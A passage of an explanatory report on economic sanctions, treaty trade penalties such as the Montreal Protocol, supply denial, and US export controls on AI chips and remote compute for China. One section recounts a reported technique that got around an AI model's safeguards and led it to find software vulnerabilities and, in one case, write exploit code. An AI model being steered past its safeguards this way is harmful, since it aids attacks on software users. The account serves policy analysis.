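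Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, examined why sanctions by many countries had worked no better than sanctions by one. He found that coalitions without the backing of an international organisation tend to fall apart, because members are tempted to resume trade and the target knows it can wait. An organisation can hold a coalition together by reassuring members that the others are complying. The UN did this at first for the sanctions on North Korea, but its backing is worth much less once a permanent member of the Security Council stops cooperating.

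### Iran from agreement to war

American sanctions on their own did little to stop Iran's nuclear programme, because Iran had traded little with the United States since its revolution. The UN imposed sanctions from 2006, and in 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half, but the country kept building centrifuges and had about 19,000 by 2013.

Millar and colleagues report that under a 2015 agreement, Iran reduced its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98% and shut down two-thirds of its centrifuges. American officials estimated that this increased the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, Iran got relief from sanctions and permission to keep enriching uranium, which the Security Council had ordered it to stop. The sanctions probably contributed to the delay, but the governments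 that imposed them had to drop part of their original demand.

Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored the American sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying. CNAS treats this as one of several broken assurances that have led governments to expect punishment whatever they do. Iran began to exceed the agreed limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

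The agreement also let a party bring back UN sanctions without a new vote to impose them. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The sanctions returned a month later, including an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on enrichment. Russia and China declared this invalid and said they would not comply.

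The restored UN sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance, and it still keeps inspectors out of its enrichment sites. Iran had already lost most of its trade with the West, so the sanctions could probably do little further damage. A second war began in February 2026, and the bombing makes it hard to judge the effect of the sanctions separately. A government under attack may want a nuclear deterrent more than before, and it has little reason to believe that compliance would bring peace.

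### The embargo on Iraq

Iraq suffered the most severe sanctions of the period. Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned almost all trade with it, exempting only medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. After the Gulf War the Council kept the embargo in place to make Iraq disarm. Pape estimates that Iraq lost 48% of its national product for over five years, more than three times the loss he records for any other target.

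Critics of the embargo said for years that it had killed half a million children, but several surveys after Saddam Hussein's fall did not find the rise in child deaths behind that figure. The figure came from surveys that UNICEF carried out with the Iraqi government and published in 1999. They seemed to show that deaths before the age of five had risen from 56 to 131 per thousand births in most of the country. UNICEF calculated that about 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the improvement of the 1980s had continued. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had manipulated the data in the 1999 surveys.

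The embargo still did serious harm. Wages collapsed, and Iraq struggled to repair the water and power systems that American bombing had damaged in 1991. From late 1996 it could sell oil under UN supervision to pay for food and medicine. But two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian programme in Baghdad, Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, resigned in protest at the suffering. Most families depended on government rations, which probably strengthened the government's hold on them. Pape describes a similar shift in Rhodesia, where sanctions reduced black people's incomes while white people's standard of living rose.

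Iraq also shows how much the verdict on sanctions depends on what the sender wanted. In 1997 Pape wrote that Iraq had not given in, but by then it had already suspended its weapons programmes. Fuhrmann, in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, lists Iraq among the countries that yielded because sanctions turned out worse than they had expected. The embargo also kept money from a government that planned to resume the programmes later. Military defeat and UN inspectors also contributed, and nobody can say how much each mattered.

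Saddam had little prospect of relief in any case. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In the inequality above, *r* was close to *p*, so Iraq had little to gain by proving that it had disarmed.

After the embargo on Iraq, the UN largely abandoned embargoes on whole economies in favour of sanctions on named people, companies and goods. These harm fewer civilians, but usually put less pressure on the government. A threat of sanctions harms nobody if it works, but the sender must sometimes carry out its threats to stay believable. It usually does so against a government that won't yield, and ordinary people may then suffer for years.

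### Too much of a tool

The Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions twice between 1945 and 1990 and eight times from 1991 to 1994, by Pape's count. A 2021 Treasury review counted 9,421 US sanctions designations, up from 912 in 2000.

A government that often imposes sanctions is easier to believe when it threatens them, but frequent use also reduces the damage that the next sanctions can do. A country that has already lost most of its trade with the West has less left to lose, and other countries have a reason to prepare by finding new buyers, building smuggling networks or holding fewer dollars. Jacob Lew, then the US treasury secretary, warned in 2016 that overuse could drive business away from the American financial system. The dollar still dominates world finance, so any such shift has been slow, but North Korea's smuggling networks show that a determined target can get much better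 at evading sanctions over two decades.

Overusing sanctions also makes it harder to promise relief from them. The United States has sanctioned Iran over terrorism, missiles and human rights as well as its nuclear programme, and many of those measures stayed in force after the 2015 agreement. Foreign banks and companies that feared American penalties were slow to return, so Iran gained less from the agreement than it had expected.

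To make sanctions relief believable, Miller suggests that presidents consult Congress more closely on nuclear deals, so that successors are less likely to abandon them, and that governments use export credits to get trade moving quickly. He also says the United States may sometimes have to lift sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons. That would probably make its promises more attractive, but it would give up pressure over terrorism or human rights in exchange for nuclear restraint, and Congress has often resisted such bargains.

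## Trade restrictions that make joining worthwhile

Governments usually impose sanctions on one state at a time, after it has done something they object to. A treaty can instead set a trade penalty in advance for every state that does not join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did this for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the UN eventually joined.

A state that gives up such a chemical bears the whole cost, but the benefit is spread over the world. It therefore does best by keeping the chemical while others give it up, which economists call free riding. If most states reason this way, few will act. No court or police force can make a state join a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members are better off staying in than leaving. The economist Scott Barrett, who developed much of the theory of such treaties, complains in *International Cooperation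 and the International Commons* (2000) that negotiators focus on targets and give little thought to who will join and why. He also warns against being reassured that states nearly always comply with the treaties they sign, because they may sign only those that require what they were willing to do anyway.

### Trade, time and money

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) reports that the United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95% and the Europeans wanted only a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998 in the Montreal Protocol. Later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out and added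 other chemicals.

The protocol limits consumption as well as production, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a member can't meet its limits by closing its factories and buying from abroad. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from non-members, and to give no new aid or credit for exporting CFC plants to them. A non-member that obeys the limits and reports its data can be exempted from these restrictions without joining.

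Negotiators had also planned to ban products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts decided the ban was unworkable, and members never adopted it.

Poorer countries used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to use many more. Those that consumed less than 0.3 kg per person got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid their costs. The fund began with $240 million, and rich members had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007 (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the rich countries had agreed to pay. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic study of the protocol, argued that the ten-year delay made the agreement unstable, but membership kept growing.

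The Montreal Protocol began with 24 signatories and now has 198 parties. Rich members had to phase out CFCs by 1996 and developing members by 2010 (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023, *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*). Countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide, according to *Lessons for COP30* (Jenish, 2025). Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic.

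The protocol has had some problems. Many farmers kept using the pesticide methyl bromide under exemptions. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions have since fallen. The episode also shows why the protocol can work without inspectors, since instruments can detect illegal production from the air hundreds of kilometres away. Many users also switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed to limit those too in 2016.

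### A game with ten states

A simple game in the style of Barrett's shows how a trade restriction can overcome free riding. Suppose that ten states can each ban a harmful product. A state that bans it loses 3, but its ban gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten ban the product, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. But whatever the others do, a state loses 3 and gains only 1 by adding its own ban, so no state bans the product and all of them get 0.

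Now suppose that states which join a treaty must ban the product and stop trading with outsiders. For each pair of one member and one outsider, both lose 0.5. If *m* other states are already in, a state gets

joining: (*m* + 1) − 3 − 0.5(9 − *m*)

staying out: *m* − 0.5*m*

The gain from joining is the difference between the two, *m* − 6.5.

| Other states already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Gain from joining |
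|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.5 | 0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

A state now wants to join if at least seven others have, and to stay out otherwise. Barrett calls this a coordination game, because each state's best choice is to do what most of the others do. Ten members and no members are both stable outcomes. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, find that states can't be relied on to reach the better outcome if they decide separately whether to link trade to a common goal.

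The treaty can solve this problem by taking effect only when eight states have ratified it, so that early joiners risk nothing. The eighth state brings the treaty into force and gets 4 instead of 0, and the last two gain by following. Eight is also the smallest stable membership, because in a treaty of seven any member would gain 0.5 by leaving. Once all ten have joined, no trade is lost because there are no outsiders. The Montreal Protocol had a similar clause, which required eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption.

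A harsher trade ban cannot make up for having too few founders. If a coalition had four or fewer members, a state that joined would lose more trading partners than it gained, so a harsher ban would make joining even less attractive. Similarly, *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* finds that sanctions can enlarge a climate coalition that is already large, but that retaliation may break up a small one.

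The game also shows why it helps to combine threats with payments. Suppose that nine states have joined and that a ban would cost the tenth 6 instead of 3. The tenth would get 4 by joining and 4.5 by staying out, so a payment of just over 0.5 would persuade it to join. If it could trade freely from outside, the payment would have to be more than 5. Barrett adds that payments make the threat fairer, because without them it may force countries to pay for protecting something they have no interest in protecting. Payments also create a new free-rider problem, because each rich member would prefer the others to pay.

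### The argument for copying the design

Supporters of similar treaties for other technologies can argue as follows:

1. Outsiders depend on trade to get the good or to sell it.
2. Members supply most of it, so outsiders can't do nearly as well by trading among themselves.
3. Substitutes exist, or soon will, so a member can give up the good at a bearable cost.
4. Outsiders believe that members will really bar the trade.
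5. A treaty with enough founding members will therefore attract most of the other states, and members will rarely have to carry out the threat.

The threat is the hardest part to make believable, because a trade ban also hurts the states that impose it. In the game, each of nine members loses 0.5 by barring trade with the tenth, and gains nothing in return if the tenth never joins. Barrett argues that members of the Montreal Protocol had a selfish reason to bar trade. If they had closed their own CFC factories and kept buying from outsiders, production would have moved abroad, a shift economists call leakage. If each member would lose 0.7 to leakage under free trade, barring trade leaves it 0.2 better off even if the outsider never joins.

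This reasoning works less well for other problems. Barrett notes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. Making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, so a climate treaty would have to restrict trade in nearly everything, and a trade war might follow. *Boon or Bane?* points out that most studies that favour tariffs against free riders assume outsiders can't retaliate. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated an embargo on countries that stay out of a climate agreement and found that it could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how much the countries differed.

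Members of the Montreal Protocol never had to impose the trade ban on outsiders. Barrett takes this as a sign that the threat was enough to make states join, but they may have joined for other reasons, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the threat. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether the threat of sanctions has kept a state from starting a nuclear programme.

Two other pieces of evidence support Barrett. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its deadline, other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and Barrett reports that this worked. Russia also received foreign money to close its CFC factories, so the threat wasn't the only cause. Separately, Lundberg and colleagues found that countries ratified amendments to the protocol faster after signing regional trade agreements, especially agreements with clauses on ozone. They suggest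 that governments didn't want to endanger their gains from trade, but governments that like signing trade agreements may also be quicker to ratify treaties in general. Still, the result fits the broader finding that treaties with enforcement tend to do better.

### Cheap substitutes

A rival explanation is that the trade ban mattered much less, and that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because substitutes had become cheap enough for the main producers to want a phase-out anyway.

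Sunstein reports that American industry began to change its position in 1986, apparently because it had made significant progress on safe substitutes. He also cites US Environmental Protection Agency estimates, in 1985 dollars, that following the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, would be $3,575 billion if the world took part and $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone. The estimates run to 2165, and Sunstein acknowledges that they are very uncertain. But the benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the cost even if the agency had overstated them fifty times over.

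If these estimates are roughly right, the United States was not in the same position as the states in the game. It expected its own ban to return about 65 times what it cost, whereas a ban in the game returns only a third of its cost to the state that adopts it. If a ban in the game cost less than 1, every state would adopt one without a treaty, and the threat to bar trade would be unnecessary. Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable". He notes that the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market.

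In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2025) disputes the idea that substitutes for CFCs were readily available. The working-paper version compares molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that have similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. After governments signed the protocol, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%. The comparison rules out a general boom in chemical research as the explanation, but the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, reported in 1985, might have sent chemists looking for substitutes even without a treaty.

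Both accounts are probably partly right. By 1986 the big producers could see that substitutes were feasible, and the protocol then guaranteed a market large enough to justify developing them. Low costs explain well why the United States pushed for the treaty, but less well why Britain and France, which had urged caution, accepted deep cuts, or why almost every developing country joined. Trade restrictions and payments are more likely to have mattered in those cases, though the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Dugoua's result is encouraging for anyone designing a new treaty because it suggests that not all the substitutes have to exist at the start.

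### Chips and DNA

Some proposals for AI borrow from this design. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues that would require states seeking a safety certificate to restrict trade in AI products with states that lack one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that access to computing resources could also depend on taking part.

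Restricting trade in advanced chips could press countries to join an AI treaty, because most countries import the chips and a few control the designs, the factories and the machines inside the factories. The restrictions would work only if those few countries joined, and a long embargo would give an outsider a reason to build its own industry. Chip companies would lose sales, but a government that limited AI training at home would have a selfish reason to keep chips from outsiders, since developers could otherwise move their training runs abroad. The weak point is that a government that expects the most capable AI to decide future wars has no substitute for it, whereas a refrigerator works just as well with another coolant.

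Made-to-order DNA is nearly the opposite case. If the treaty only required makers to check orders and customers, a legitimate laboratory would still get the same molecule, perhaps a few days later, so checked DNA would be an almost perfect substitute for unchecked DNA. Members would also have a reason to bar imports from makers that skip the checks, because those makers could undercut the members' own companies. But companies in many countries make DNA, and laboratories can buy machines to make short pieces themselves, so cutting off outsiders would be harder.

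A single state that stays out of a treaty could do far more damage with AI or biotechnology than with CFCs. In the ten-state game, one holdout still leaves each of the nine members with 5.5, because nine-tenths of the benefit arrives. If none of the benefit arrived unless all ten states took part, the same holdout would leave each member with −3.5, the cost of its own ban plus the trade it had given up. The benefit might depend on every state in this way if one laboratory could release an engineered virus, or one country could build an AI that nobody controls.

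## Withholding supplies: from nuclear equipment to AI chips

Members of the Montreal Protocol threatened to cut off supplies to non-members to get them to join. A group of suppliers can also withhold a good simply to keep a buyer from having it. This policy, called supply denial, usually delays the buyer's programme without ending it.

Supply denial has four steps:

1. The suppliers choose an input that the programme needs, that few companies make and that would take years to copy.
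2. Their governments agree on a common list, because a buyer refused by one country will try the next.
3. Each government makes its exporters apply for a licence, and officials ask who will use the goods and for what.
4. Officials check later that the goods are still where the exporter said they would be.

A determined buyer can find a supplier outside the group, smuggle, use an inferior substitute or learn to make the input itself. Withholding supplies delays the buyer until it gets enough by these methods combined, and how much is enough depends on the technology. A country that wants a nuclear bomb can use centrifuges of a 1970s design, so it has to reach a fixed standard only once, while a country that wants to compete in frontier AI has to keep up with chips that improve every year.

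### Propellers and centrifuges

CoCom, the committee that kept listed goods from the Warsaw Pact, lasted from 1949 to 1994 and grew to 17 members without a treaty. The Soviet Union responded by stealing and copying technology. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and in the early 1980s a KGB officer gave French intelligence thousands of documents about a large operation to steal Western technology. Soviet computers nevertheless stayed years behind Western ones. The embargo was probably only partly responsible, since Soviet factories had little incentive to innovate anyway.

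One dishonest exporter could do a lot of damage. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, after telling Japan's licensing authorities that the machines were a simpler model. The sale became a scandal in 1987. Its military effect is uncertain because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

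The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Soviet Union was a founding member, because neither superpower wanted more countries to have the bomb. The group now has 48 member governments, which agree on guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own laws. The group's first list covered equipment made specially for nuclear work. Iraq evaded the controls by buying ordinary industrial machinery, and in 1992 the group added a list of dual-use goods.

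The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan found bigger gaps. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and at the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan's agents then bought components one at a time from European companies, many of which were on no control list. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In 2003 Western governments intercepted centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. The parts came from a factory in Malaysia, which wasn't a member of the suppliers' group.

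Pakistan probably had enough enriched uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s, about a decade after Khan's return. Libya bought much of what it needed from him but never enriched any uranium, so the length of the delay seems to depend heavily on the skill of the buyer's own engineers. The physicist R. Scott Kemp has argued that many countries could build simple centrifuges without foreign help. If he is right, the controls mainly delay governments that would rather buy the technology than develop it themselves.

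### Where the chip supply narrows

It is easier to deny a country advanced AI chips than centrifuges, because a few companies dominate the chips' production. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's in Taiwan. Printing the finest patterns on a chip requires extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of this memory.

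On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security required licences to send advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own rules on chipmaking equipment the following year. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports that ASML restricts exports of its high-end machines to China. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its controls. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the December rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

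Restricting chipmaking equipment as well as chips is very important, because a ban on chips alone would give Chinese factories a captive market and still let them buy the machines they need to supply it.

### A threshold and the chips built to fit it

The chip rules need a number that separates a data-centre chip from one in a games console. Since 2023 this has been total processing performance (TPP), which is

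TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each value.

Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800. The 2022 rule used a similar measure and covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, whose slower connections made them legal to export. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area.

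Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of just under 2,400. The H20 is much worse than the H100 at training, but it reads its memory faster, which makes it good at running finished models. The threshold was based on arithmetic, so it did not limit memory speed.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence required since 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | Licence required since 2022 |
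| H20 | 2,400 | Free sale until April 2025; licence required since then |
| H200 | 15,800, with more and faster memory than the H100 | Normally refused until December 2025; licences possible since then |

American policy reversed twice in 2025. In April the government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence, and in July it told the company it would grant licences after all. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. China then discouraged its companies from buying the chip. In December Donald Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the far more powerful H200, with the government taking a 25% share. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* attributes the decision partly to intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

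A congressional committee later published the licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send China 3.4 million advanced chips and got approval for 879,000, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Few of the approved chips may have arrived. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China, and the records mark several of the largest approved orders as "not shipped" (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*).

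### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company could also use chips that never entered China. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* describes a reported case in which engineers took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysian data centres that had American chips, planning to bring the resulting models home. Other companies rented computing power over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that a company selling computing power exports nothing, because no chip, software or blueprint goes to the customer.

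A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of TPP. Restricted companies are those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

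In H100 chips, the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

This agrees with TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. The training run described at the start, of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, would take one chip 475 years and 760 chips about seven and a half months. A company can therefore rent enough chips for research and small models without a licence, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

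The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share work. A company that rents 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites seems to stay under the limit, but would struggle to train one large model on them.

The bureau also applied the rule to chips it had already let out of the country. National Law Review (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs a licence if it starts selling this much computing power to a restricted company, even if its chips arrived years ago. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre won't tell its supplier who its customers are, the supplier must resolve the doubt or the bureau will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

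Computing power used only to recommend products, posts or videos is exempt, but this exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can be used to build advanced AI models. According to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report, Alibaba and ByteDance rent chips in Malaysia and build such models alongside their shopping and video businesses. This is the problem of distinguishability again, and the supplier responsible for checking how the chips are used has a commercial interest in keeping its customer.

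The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers unusually likely to let chips reach forbidden users. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Other provisions stop Chinese chip designers from ordering chips from foreign factories based only on their own assurances about what the chips can do. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* cites a report that Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences.

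Finally, the bureau repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which Joe Biden's administration had published in January 2025. That rule would have sorted countries into tiers, with licences and quotas for most of them, and would have controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of the most capable closed models. Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The new rule leaves most countries alone unless they serve restricted customers, but it is stricter on small orders. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much computing power in such orders without a licence.

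WilmerHale also doubts that the bureau has the authority to regulate a foreign company's sale of computing power. The bureau had supported a bill to grant it that authority, which passed the House of Representatives but hasn't become law. The official announcement includes an unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government, which may affect how strictly officials enforce the rule.

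### Ten governments, without the Netherlands or Taiwan

On 15 November 2026, as the bureau prepared to publish the rule, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains* follows the *Financial Times* in listing only nine signatories, omitting Singapore.

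The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, to protect ports, power and computer networks, and to set up working groups on subjects such as security and supply chains. This political declaration is much weaker than CoCom's common list and veto. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, didn't sign. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, hadn't signed either, though Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that it was expected to join the following week, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission.

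The partners also have reason to wonder how steady American policy will be. The United States launched Pax Silica, the initiative behind the declaration, in December 2025, the same week that Trump allowed advanced Nvidia chips to go to China, as AFP's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* reports. CoCom's members often complained that Washington wanted stricter rules for them than for its own exporters, and the partners could easily make the same complaint.

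### Eighteen days without a model

In June 2026 the United States applied an export control to AI models themselves. Anthropic, an American AI company, had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either of two Anthropic models, inside or outside the United States. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that Anthropic was cutting off every customer. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping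 US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The technique led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it tested several weaker models and they could find the same flaws. That would make the order hard to justify, but Anthropic is an interested party and the government published no detailed case. On 26 June the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

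The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no earlier case in which the department treated a model itself as a controlled item, or required a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department withdrew the order so soon that it remains unclear whether the courts would accept such a control.

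The order does show how quickly a government can withhold a model that runs on its developer's own computers. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day, whereas a chip already in Malaysia can stay in use for years. The method wouldn't work on a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies. It was also very imprecise, since an order aimed at foreigners took the models away from Americans as well.

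### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's computing power are rough because there are no public records of smuggled chips or of how much computing power companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its own estimate as reliable only to within a factor of ten. Most researchers count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

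Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The low end roughly matches the number of chips that appear in indictments and press investigations. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that in 2026 China gets 24% of its AI computing power by renting it abroad and about 22% from smuggled chips, according to Mint.

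Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often differ, but rarely by a factor of six. In one American prosecution described by Mint, an export officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's servers and saw dummy servers with stickers taken from the real ones. According to the indictment, the company had sent at least $510 million of servers to China.

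The Commerce Department had eight such officers worldwide in 2025, one of them in Southeast Asia. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026.

China's own production is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Feith's *AI American Dream*, a Hudson Institute paper that defends the controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The same estimate puts US production at 6.89 million, so Huawei's output would be about 1–2% of that.

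A B300 does roughly two and a half times as much training computation as an H100, so American output in 2026 would equal about 17 million H100s, more than eight times China's stock at the end of 2025. Other countries will buy some of those chips, but the gap is still very large.

### Why the models are only six months behind

Chinese models lag behind American ones by much less than Chinese hardware does. Mint reports that researchers in both countries put the American lead in models at roughly six months. If Chinese developers had an eighth of the computing power available to American ones, then with fourfold annual growth the delay formula given earlier would predict a lag of ln 8 / ln 4 = 1.5 years, three times the reported figure.

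Part of the difference may come from how developers use their chips. American companies spend much of their computing power on serving customers, while a Chinese company can put a larger share into training one good model. Scarcity has also pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip, as BOFIT notes. They can learn from published research, and some train their models on the answers of American models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this practice as one way China tries to make up for a large and growing shortage of computing power.

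A six-month lag therefore doesn't mean that the controls delayed China by six months. Without them, Chinese developers might have lagged anyway, or might have caught up. The lag also doesn't measure how widely a country can use its models. A country with few chips may train an excellent model but be unable to run as many copies as its rival, which could matter more for an army or an economy than the release date.

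By the same formula, if the November 2026 rule removed all the computing power that China rents abroad, about 24% of the total, Chinese developers would reach any given level about two and a half months later. If better policing also stopped all the smuggling, the delay would be about five months. Both estimates assume that the developers replace none of the computing power they lose. With twofold annual growth, the delays would be twice as long.

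Few controls work that completely. The rule has shown some signs of an early effect. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The Malaysian arm of a Dubai data-centre operator that supplies Alibaba pulled out of a $49 million land deal a day after the rule came into force. But some people in the industry told the *Wall Street Journal* that small operators with only Chinese customers may now find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China.

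Licensing decisions could easily outweigh smuggling. The H200 has the same total processing performance as the H100, so the 879,000 chips approved by May 2026 had more computing power than all the chips smuggled through 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. If they had all arrived, they would have increased China's stock of computing power by over 40%.

### Time bought or self-sufficiency sooner

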